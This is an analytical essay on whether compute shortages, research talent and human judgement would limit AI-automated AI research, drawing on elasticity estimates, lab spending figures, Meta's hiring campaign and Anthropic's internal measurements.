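The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is zero, a company needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs one driver for each lorry. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

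Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula to AI research. If experimental compute and labour have equal weights, and σ is the elasticity, then

research effort = (½ × compute^p + ½ × labour^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, research effort is the square root of compute × labour.

Suppose that compute and labour both start at 1, and that automation multiplies labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then p is −1 and research effort rises only from 1 to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. The table gives the increase in research effort for other cases.

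| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |

The results are fairly similar with ten times the labour. A company could therefore automate much of its research before it could tell from its own progress whether compute would limit that progress.

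Equal weights mean that 1% more labour and 1% more compute would add the same amount to research today. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks this is roughly right. AI companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so more of either input still seems useful.

The elasticity also changes what acceleration requires once AI can do all the research labour. In the notation used earlier, Whitfill and Wu's conditions are:

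- **σ above 1:** r must be greater than 1.
- **σ equal to 1:** r multiplied by the weight on labour must be greater than 1.
- **σ below 1:** improvements must get easier to find as software gets better (β below 0).

With equal weights, the condition for an elasticity of exactly 1 requires r to be above 2. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, so they all fail this condition, though they all meet the one for an elasticity above 1. Whitfill and Wu find the condition for an elasticity below 1 fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could make progress accelerate without any help from AI.

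An elasticity a little below 1 would still allow a burst of progress. At 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold, and the slowdown comes later.

### Evidence from four developers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should have spent a larger share of their research budgets on compute. If companies need both together, the share spent on compute should have fallen along with its price.

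The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% increase in wages relative to the price of compute. That elasticity (2.58) is high enough for a huge automated workforce to overcome a shortage of chips.

However, this calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. As models grow, a company needs more compute to test an idea at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, measured as research compute divided by training compute. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, but companies still shifted their spending towards compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from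 zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results. The version with an elasticity of 2.58 uses somewhat better data. But if that version were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and adding it reversed the answer.

The near-frontier version has its own serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the calculation can measure only how staff numbers changed with prices. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest the ratio varies. For every dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent about $9 on other research compute, while MiniMax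 spent about $3.40.

The higher estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed their method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line. Both figures also come from companies whose researchers were almost all human, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if the workforce grew a thousandfold.

More recent theory has not filled the gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human labour in research, but leaves shortages of experimental and training compute to future work.

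### Could AI researchers manage with fewer experiments?

Davidson doubts that compute would stop an acceleration early on. He is persuaded partly by the fact that research compute has grown by several orders of magnitude relative to the number of researchers. If the elasticity were far below 1, researchers would now be so scarce relative to compute that extra chips would be almost worthless, yet companies are buying more than ever. Davidson concludes that the elasticity in the simplest model is probably above 0.83. That range includes values on both sides of the dividing line, but it excludes the most severe limits in the table.

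The argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Davidson guesses that companies can run slightly fewer of these than a decade ago, because their largest training runs have grown faster than their total compute. If so, there has been no large increase in experiments that could have exposed a shortage of researchers.

One thought experiment against the near-frontier version involves a company with all of OpenAI's chips but a staff that thinks ten times more slowly. If researchers and near-frontier experiments were strong complements, more chips would not help this company, because its staff could not prepare experiments fast enough to use the chips it already had. That seems wrong, because the company could have computers search automatically through thousands of designs, or run every test at full size. Davidson considers this probably the best argument against the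 near-frontier version, but not a decisive one. Someone who believes in a strict compute limit can accept that the slow company would have no use for more chips.

AI researchers might also get more out of each experiment. They could check code more carefully, abandon failing runs sooner, and do more of their testing on small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips.

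Predicting the results of large experiments from small ones would prevent a compute shortage only if AI kept getting better at it. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if this ability stays fixed, it raises the number of useful experiments once and leaves the conditions for acceleration unchanged. More efficient training does not help either, because it reduces the compute each experiment needs but improves the company's best model by just as much, so the company can run no more experiments near the frontier than before.

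Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others, and adding chips does not always shorten the wait. Davidson expects this to slow research somewhat but doubts that it imposes a hard limit, since the same reasoning would imply that other sciences gain nothing from expanding beyond a certain size.

Today's agents have so far shown little ability to replace experiments with better thinking. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars on inference and experiments. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and additional spending on them produced gains for longer. The agents' results come from a single run, and stronger models might not level off so soon.

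### Methods that pay off at scale

A shortage of training compute could also reduce the value of what AI researchers discover. An earlier study estimated that better methods made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace where that gain came from. They reversed the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same quality. Most of the improvements mattered little, and none of the changes to components had as much as a twofold effect. All the improvements together, including the transformer design itself, made the small model only about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced.

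But the transformer's advantage grew with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives early transformers a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies this by another 3.7, and it too matters more in large runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the study could explain.

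The study extrapolates very far beyond its experiments. Its largest model had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would make a large difference at 2023 scale. The study also ran no experiments on training data and did not cover reasoning models. Its finding that gains depend on scale is therefore better supported than the figure of 352.

If the finding is right, estimates of r from past progress may be too high for a company that cannot increase its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year in frontier training runs but only 1.5-fold in small ones. Using the slower rate in their calculation would lower r from 1 to about 0.37 and the strength of the present feedback from 0.56 to about 0.21. Those estimates may be too low for a leading developer, whose fixed supply of chips would already be very large.

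Methods that work best at scale are also harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a valuable method may look unimpressive in a small test, or even make small models worse. This supports the view that researchers need near-frontier experiments. But the same team found the transformer's growing advantage by training very small models at several sizes and following the trend. AI researchers could do the same, if such trends prove reliable.

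Cunningham and colleagues argue that researchers may have favoured large-scale methods only because they expected to have more chips. If the supply of chips were fixed, a company could direct its AI researchers towards small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The modest gains at small scale so far are weak evidence against this plan, because the richest developers have had little reason to try it.

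### Who gains when compute is scarce?

The earlier illustration of two firms with the same chips, six months apart, shows how much depends on the elasticity. Let λ be 1 and β be 0.5, which makes r equal to 2, slightly above Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate. Once the automated workforce is very large, the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's develops as follows:

| Elasticity | At the start | After one year |
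|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 1, with equal weights | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Below 1 | 1.90 | 1.48 |

A break in the historical pattern would require the leader to pull away from a rival with the same chips, which happens only if the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, the leader's better software gives it more AI researchers than the follower has, but they have to wait for experiments, and the leader can run no more of those than the follower can.

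The gap between firms with unequal numbers of chips would widen in all three cases. With human researchers, doubling a company's experimental compute raises its research effort by only 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and 46% if it is 2, because the staff stays the same size. Once AI does the work, more chips also mean more researchers, so doubling a company's chips doubles the research it can do with the same software. Automation therefore makes owning chips more valuable even if it never accelerates progress.

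This could remove one way for developers with less compute to compete. While people do most of the research, an unusually good team can make up for a shortage of chips, which may help explain how Anthropic overtook OpenAI. If every company could run AI researchers of similar quality, the company with the most chips would have the most researchers as well as the most experiments.

Developers can also rent compute from each other. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. If compute were the main limit on progress, the companies whose software made the most of each chip would be the best customers. A company with the best software could then use that advantage to get more compute, if it had the money and the owners were willing to supply a rival.

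Under a compute limit, each failed experiment would also use a larger share of the leader's compute, and the leader has to try many ideas to find the few that work. A follower that learns which ones succeeded can skip many of the failed experiments. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the Chinese developers' budgets. MiniMax spent a larger share on final training runs than OpenAI, as a company that skipped experiments would, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Even a follower that avoided every failed experiment would need enough chips to use the leader's methods.

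## How much do human researchers add to capability gains?

Some AI companies pay one researcher as much as a whole department. They would have little reason to do so if chips alone decided which developer leads, so they evidently believe that a few people make a large difference. If they are right, a company could lose its lead if those people left, and an AI system that matched the best researchers would be worth far more than one that matched ordinary ones.

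### Pay and skill

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the highest-paid researchers at leading developers earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times what most of their colleagues earn and over a hundred times the pay of a typical postdoc (a junior academic researcher). These figures are rough, and the highest come from news reports. One explanation is that the top researchers are that much better. They may have better research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Some can also make many ambitious changes in a single training run and rely on intuition to get them right, while most people would have to test each change separately.

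But small differences in skill can also produce large differences in pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect, which occurs when one person can serve a very large market and several slightly worse performers cannot replace one better one. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and few people remember who came second. A slightly better plumber earns only slightly more because a plumber can serve only one customer at a time. In the United States, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

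AI research meets both of Rosen's conditions. One improvement to a model can reach ChatGPT's almost one billion users, and companies have too few chips to make up for poor judgement by testing every idea. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something useful from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they all learn the same two things. Suppose each insight is worth $30 million to the company and a very good researcher earns $1 million. The company would gain by paying the star up to $30 million for the third insight, so the star could earn thirty times as much for producing one and a half times as many insights.

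The example depends on the very good researchers all missing the same thing. If each had an independent 20% chance of learning from any given experiment, two would together learn from 3.6 of the ten on average, and the company would do better to hire both than to hire the star. Real researchers probably fall in between, since they read the same papers but have different specialities.

The ideas of copies of a single AI system would overlap much more than people's do. A follower with a slightly weaker system might run a million copies and still gain only two insights from each round of ten experiments, while a leader with the same chips gained three. If each insight made training 20% more efficient, the leader's advantage would grow by 20% every round and reach sixfold, or about 12 ECI points, after ten rounds. This assumes that the follower copies none of the leader's insights and that better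 research taste stays equally valuable as the easy ideas run out. Under those assumptions, a small difference in taste would matter more than a large difference in the number of AI researchers.

A hundredfold pay gap is weak evidence of a hundredfold skill gap, because pay also reflects things other than skill. Companies that believe they are competing for trillions of dollars will pay a great deal for a slightly better chance of winning. A top researcher may know the results of expensive experiments that a new employer would otherwise have to repeat, and many top researchers also manage teams.

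The skill gap could still be large. Research requires several skills, and if their effects multiply, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of five skills is 7.6 times as productive. Nobody has a good way to check whether this happens. METR's RE-Bench tests people and AI systems on small, isolated research tasks, whereas work at a leading developer can involve millions of lines of code, vague goals and extensive coordination.

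### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta came close to running an experiment on how much research talent matters. In early 2025 it had plenty of chips but had fallen behind, and its Llama 4 models disappointed. That summer it created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, allegedly with packages worth $100 million.

The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Using a scaling law fitted to a series of small models, Meta estimated that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick, its model from a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Muse Wonder Full followed in October and scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher at the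 time, with 58, but newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had overtaken Meta's by late November.

The new staff were not responsible for the whole tenfold gain in efficiency. Methods across the industry improved threefold to tenfold during the same year, on the estimates given earlier. A threefold improvement would mean that Meta's own efforts contributed a further factor of more than three, while a tenfold improvement would mean they contributed very little. Meta also had room to catch up, since Mertens and colleagues estimated that it had been getting about half as much from its compute as OpenAI.

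Much else changed at Meta too. Over nine months it rebuilt its training software and changed how it selected data. Fortune (2026) describes a separate unit assigned to build a "data engine" to improve the models faster. Meta also used more hardware for the later Muse models, which it trained at Prometheus, a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI estimates that even before that, in December 2025, Meta Superintelligence Labs was using the equivalent of about a million H100 chips, with a plausible range of 600,000 to 1.6 million.

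Meta's case is still evidence against the view that only chips matter. Meta had large numbers of chips for years without leading, and about fifteen months after it changed its people and organisation, its model was within two points of the best one. But nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the improvement came from a few highly paid recruits and how much from the reorganisation, the data or the new data centre.

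A slowdown after researchers leave could also be evidence of how much they contributed, but it is harder to interpret when they leave at the end of a project, because the difficulty of starting the next project could also cause a slowdown. For example, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab who joined Meta in 2025, decided to leave in September 2026, and *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had put off his departure until Meta launched Muse.

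### Talent with fewer chips

A start-up founded by departing researchers has plenty of talent but few chips, the opposite of Meta's position. Anthropic is the most successful example. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, and about three years later its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The founders brought skills and knowledge, but they also raised billions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

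Anthropic led OpenAI in 2026 despite having less compute, but the gap in compute for research may have been small. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training that year, while Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's spending implies a share of about 60%. If those shares also applied to the chips, OpenAI had about 870,000 for research and Anthropic 720,000. That difference is worth only about one ECI point, and Anthropic's researchers would have needed to be just 20% more efficient to make up for it.

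Anthropic is also an example chosen because it succeeded. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, left Google in 2021 to co-found Character.AI. He returned to Google in 2024, and Character.AI began to rely more on other companies' models. His return fits the view that even the best researchers need a leading developer's chips, though Google also reportedly paid billions of dollars for the arrangement.

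A start-up's headcount is a poor measure of its talent. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that Reflection AI, whose founders came from DeepMind, has roughly 320 employees. It could identify only a few senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind among them. It also notes that non-compete periods of six to twelve months limit how quickly new companies can hire such people.

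DeepSeek had neither the most chips nor the highest salaries. Epoch AI estimates that its junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Its staff nevertheless developed two methods that other developers have since adopted. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts. Group relative policy optimisation trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question, so there is no need to train a second model to predict how well the first will do.

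DeepSeek's inventions suggest that researchers can have excellent taste without being paid like American stars. But its researchers were also following other labs and short of chips, and equally good researchers at a richer company might never have needed to invent the same methods.

### Staff numbers and salaries

We can estimate how much slower progress would have been if either the number of researchers or the number of chips had stopped growing. Nobody can neatly divide past progress between the two, because a company lacking either one would discover nothing.

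Ho and Whitfill collected the necessary figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They weight each input by its share of research spending, which makes sense if a company keeps buying both until another dollar spent on either would bring the same benefit. They put compute's share at about two-thirds. Using natural logarithms of the growth rates, research effort grew by

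⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

a year, which means it roughly tripled. Staff contributed 0.28 of the 1.15, or about a quarter. If OpenAI had hired at the same rate but bought no more compute, its research effort would have grown only about 1.3-fold a year.

Two-thirds is a guess, but company accounts are consistent with it. Epoch AI gives the following costs:

| Company and period | Research compute | Staff | Staff as a share of the two |
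|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At most 41% |

The Anthropic figure is an upper limit because it includes every cost other than compute, and it comes from press reports of the company's projections.

Estimates for older models are somewhat higher. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing four models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Since then, compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown three- to fourfold a year, so salaries are probably a smaller share now, even though pay has risen.

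Labour's weight affects whether automated research could accelerate by itself. The examples in the previous section gave labour and compute equal weights. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, r would have to be above 2 with those weights for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, and above 3 if labour's weight is only a third.

Salaries could be a misleading measure of research labour, though, because when two companies bid for the same star researcher, labour's share of spending rises even if nobody does any more research. Staff numbers are also a poor measure, because many new employees work in sales. Epoch AI found that in about a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. The Slop, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026. Even with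 the sales staff, that is only a 1.8-fold increase, in a year when OpenAI expected to triple its compute spending. Counting everyone as a researcher therefore probably overstates how much staff growth contributed to capability gains.

### A few large inventions or many small ones

The size of the research workforce matters more if progress comes from hundreds of small improvements than if most of it comes from a few inventions, whose inventors may be very hard to replace. Amodei described a mixture in a 2025 essay, writing that leading companies often find small improvements that make compute go about 1.2 times as far, sometimes find ones that make it go twice as far, and occasionally find one that makes it go ten times as far.

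About 13 of the small improvements would equal one of the largest if their effects multiplied, but improvements can overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of changes one at a time, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

As the previous section explained, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain they could reconstruct to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. This is weaker evidence for the importance of a few inventions than it looks, because the benefits of these two changes grew as companies bought more chips, and standard measures count that growth as new algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives the example of a company that adopts the transformer in 2018 and then changes only the size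 of its training runs. If the transformer's advantage over the older design is ten times as large in 2025 as in 2018, the company appears to have found another tenfold algorithmic improvement without inventing anything new.

Apart from those two changes, the essay estimates that core learning methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This is a rough guess by someone who admits to having no experience training language models. If it is about right, most of the measured progress in these methods came from running a few old inventions on more chips.

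Discovering some of those inventions also took a lot of compute. For example, developers got the balance between model size and training data wrong until 2022. The essay suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and that finding it required a series of very expensive runs. An equally talented team with fewer chips might have missed it.

On the other hand, some human work looks to outsiders like extra compute. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. It buys more chips, and the figure falls to 40% because a larger system is harder to connect. Its engineers then raise it back to 60%. An outsider would see a bigger computer and no improvement in methods, but without the engineers' work, the company would have lost a third of the larger computer's useful capacity.

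People also improve the training data, and in one case this seems to have saved more than new algorithms did. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy has since matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks with a model that cost $73. The essay tentatively splits this 600-fold saving into a factor of 8 from more carefully selected text, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from engineering optimisations.

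### What happens when a star scientist dies

None of this shows whether a particular researcher was irreplaceable. If Google's researchers had not invented the transformer in 2017, someone else might have done so a year or two later. We can better measure what one person contributes if we can observe the same field without them.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Such deaths are useful to study because their timing is unlikely to depend on whether a field is running out of ideas or money. After a scientist died, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover. The losses depended more on how close a co-author's research was to the scientist's than on whether the two had worked in the same place, which suggests that the scientists had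 contributed ideas as well as practical help.

This is a large loss from the absence of one colleague, but far smaller than a hundredfold pay gap might suggest. It excludes the star's own research. The effect could also be larger at an AI company, where one person's choice of experiments can shape a model the whole company depends on. An AI researcher who leaves usually joins a competitor, which hurts the old employer in a way that a death does not.

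Other differences suggest a smaller effect. A biologist's death may close a laboratory and end its grants, so the measured loss could include equipment and money as well as ideas. When an AI researcher leaves, a successor can use the same chips. Stars can also hold back other researchers. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star's death, scientists who had never worked with the star published more in the field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

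### Separating talent from compute

The main obstacle to a similar study of AI is that the best researchers join the organizations with the most chips. Epoch AI thinks the companies with the most compute probably also have the best staff. Researchers leave universities, which have few chips, for companies that have many.

Suppose one developer has ten times as many chips as another, and its better staff get twice as much out of each chip. The first developer would be 19.5 ECI points ahead, 15 because of the chips and 4.5 because of the staff. An observer who knew about only one of these advantages would credit it with the whole lead.

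Researchers' contribution is hard to separate from that of compute because success brings in more of both. Investors fund chips for teams with a good record, and a researcher with more chips can try more ideas, which makes it easier to build a good record. The developer effects in Mertens and colleagues' regression don't isolate researchers' contribution either, because they combine staff with everything else that a company does consistently.

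Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve AI software. A fuller version would compare researchers as well as budgets. A large developer could ask its researchers to predict the results of past experiments they had not seen, and use their accuracy as a measure of research taste. It could then form 60 teams, half of them from people with high scores, and randomly give half the teams in each group ten times as many chips as the rest. Every team would spend three months improving the same training method, and the company would test the resulting methods in a larger run.

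If the high-scoring teams did 50% better on both budgets, taste would be equally valuable at rich and poor companies. If their advantage disappeared on the larger budget, a company with worse researchers could overtake its rival by buying more chips. If their advantage grew, the best researchers would be most productive at the richest companies, which would make it harder for a talented team with few chips to overtake them.

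Such an experiment would be expensive, and the company might keep the results to itself. Ho and Whitfill also warn that testing whether methods work at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

A cheaper approach would use records that developers probably already have of who proposed each experiment, how many chips it used and whether the result improved a released model. Following researchers between employers would help separate the effect of their skill from that of the chips, because they take only their skill with them. People choose when to move, as Tulloch did, so the best evidence would come from events outside their control. When a data centre opens late, for example, the teams waiting for it have fewer chips for reasons unrelated to their ability. The American lottery for skilled-worker visas has similarly kept some recruits from starting work while letting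 in others with the same qualifications.

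## Which parts of AI research still need people?

AI systems now write most of the code at some leading developers, and they can run experiments that someone else has designed. People still choose most of the problems, judge ambiguous results and decide when to give up on an idea. These tasks may be a small part of the work, but they could limit how fast all of it moves. As long as they do, a company with a slightly better model cannot leave that model to build the next one on its own.

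### Why people might remain essential

Choosing a problem is a different skill from solving one. Anthropic gives the example of a new engineer who is asked to fix a broken export button, a more experienced one who is asked to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and a senior one who is asked to decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can often handle the first two requests, but Anthropic reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals. A badly chosen goal can waste months of work and a lot of computing power, however well Claude carries it out.

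Ambiguous results also require judgement. A program usually either works or doesn't, but a disappointing experiment could mean that the idea is wrong, the test was too small or the code has a bug. AI systems have few examples to learn the difference from, because researchers seldom publish their failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) cites two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The model suggested plausible strategies but was often too confident that existing methods would work. The mathematicians were not surprised, because papers in their field rarely explain why the obvious approach fails.

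Someone also has to direct the AI workforce. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If each agent needed one minute of human attention per hour, Anthropic would need 500 people supervising at every moment, or about 2,100 people working 40-hour weeks. Other AI systems do most of the monitoring. One of them flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50. This monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour, so it does not establish whether the agents' research is valuable.

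Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and its staff have more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work instant. The other ten days still take ten days, so the project goes ten times as fast. No further improvement in the AI's part can make it go any faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If people do a share h of the work at their old speed, and AI does the rest k times as fast as before, then

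speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)

| Share of the work left to people | Speed-up if AI does the rest ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

The shares in this formula are shares of the time the work used to take, which can differ greatly from shares of code. Engineers also spend time deciding what to build, reading other people's code and testing their own. If writing code took 40% of an engineer's time and AI now writes 90% of the code instantly, the engineer is only about 1.6 times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code.

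Even the tenfold figure holds only if people who used to write code are equally good at the work that remains. Ten programmers who each spent a tenth of their time choosing experiments could now do it full-time. But if only two of them have excellent research taste, the extra time doesn't increase that number.

The usual reply is that the human share will shrink. If AI takes over half of the remaining ten days of work, the project goes 20 times as fast. As long as the AI's part is nearly instant, each halving of the human share doubles the speed. Going from 98% to 99% automation therefore speeds up the project by the same factor as automating the first 50%. A company could see modest benefits for years, then very large ones as AI took over the last few tasks.

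This could also let one company work faster than another whose models seem almost as good. If the leader's model leaves 5% of the work to people and the follower's leaves 10%, the leader can work up to twice as fast, but only about 1.3 times as fast if AI does its part ten times as fast as people did. Waiting for experiments also limits both companies. If AI cannot shorten experiments that take up a fifth of a project, the project can go at most five times as fast, even with no people involved.

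Nobody knows how far the human share of AI research will fall. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently rapid automation of software and hardware research leads to an intelligence explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate. They add that there is no empirical data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much those tasks would slow progress.

Anthropic suggests that research taste might be another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. It also accepts that more compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In that case, AI research would need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer, before it could do without people.

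Some important AI research may require little taste because it has a clear measure of success. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says the company has for years tracked its basic training progress mainly with one number, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in unseen text. An AI system could test thousands of changes and keep those that improve this number. People would still have to decide whether the improvements would hold in a much larger model, and whether to pursue the number at all. OpenAI says it was not clear beforehand that particular abilities would appear as predictions improved.

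### The developers' own measurements

Anthropic's most widely quoted figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure counts the share of lines added to Anthropic's production code that the company can trace to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share, since the tracing has gaps and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* criticised an earlier version of the claim and asked Anthropic to explain what it was counting. The new definition answers part of that criticism, but a count of lines cannot show who decided what the code should do.

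Claude does best when someone has already defined success. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold gain on a real training run is unlikely.

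In another project, Claude agents looked for ways to use a weak AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The resulting method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

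Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an unclear problem, took what turned out to be a detour. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

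These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and a colleague offering a second opinion might have done well too. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both results held for research decisions in general, more than two-thirds of human decisions would have to be bad for the model to beat people overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because it suggests that models are improving at the same decisions.

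The 26% figure mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic rated its research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. The 26% is the share of work at AL4, where Claude "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, or above. None of the work reached AL5.

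Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risk. The share can also rise without people doing less. If staff completed 100 tasks a month and agents started doing 35 extra tasks that nobody had time for before, AI would lead 26% of the tasks, but people would be doing as much work as before. This is realistic because Anthropic found in an earlier staff survey that 27% of the work done with Claude would not otherwise have happened. Most employees in that survey said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

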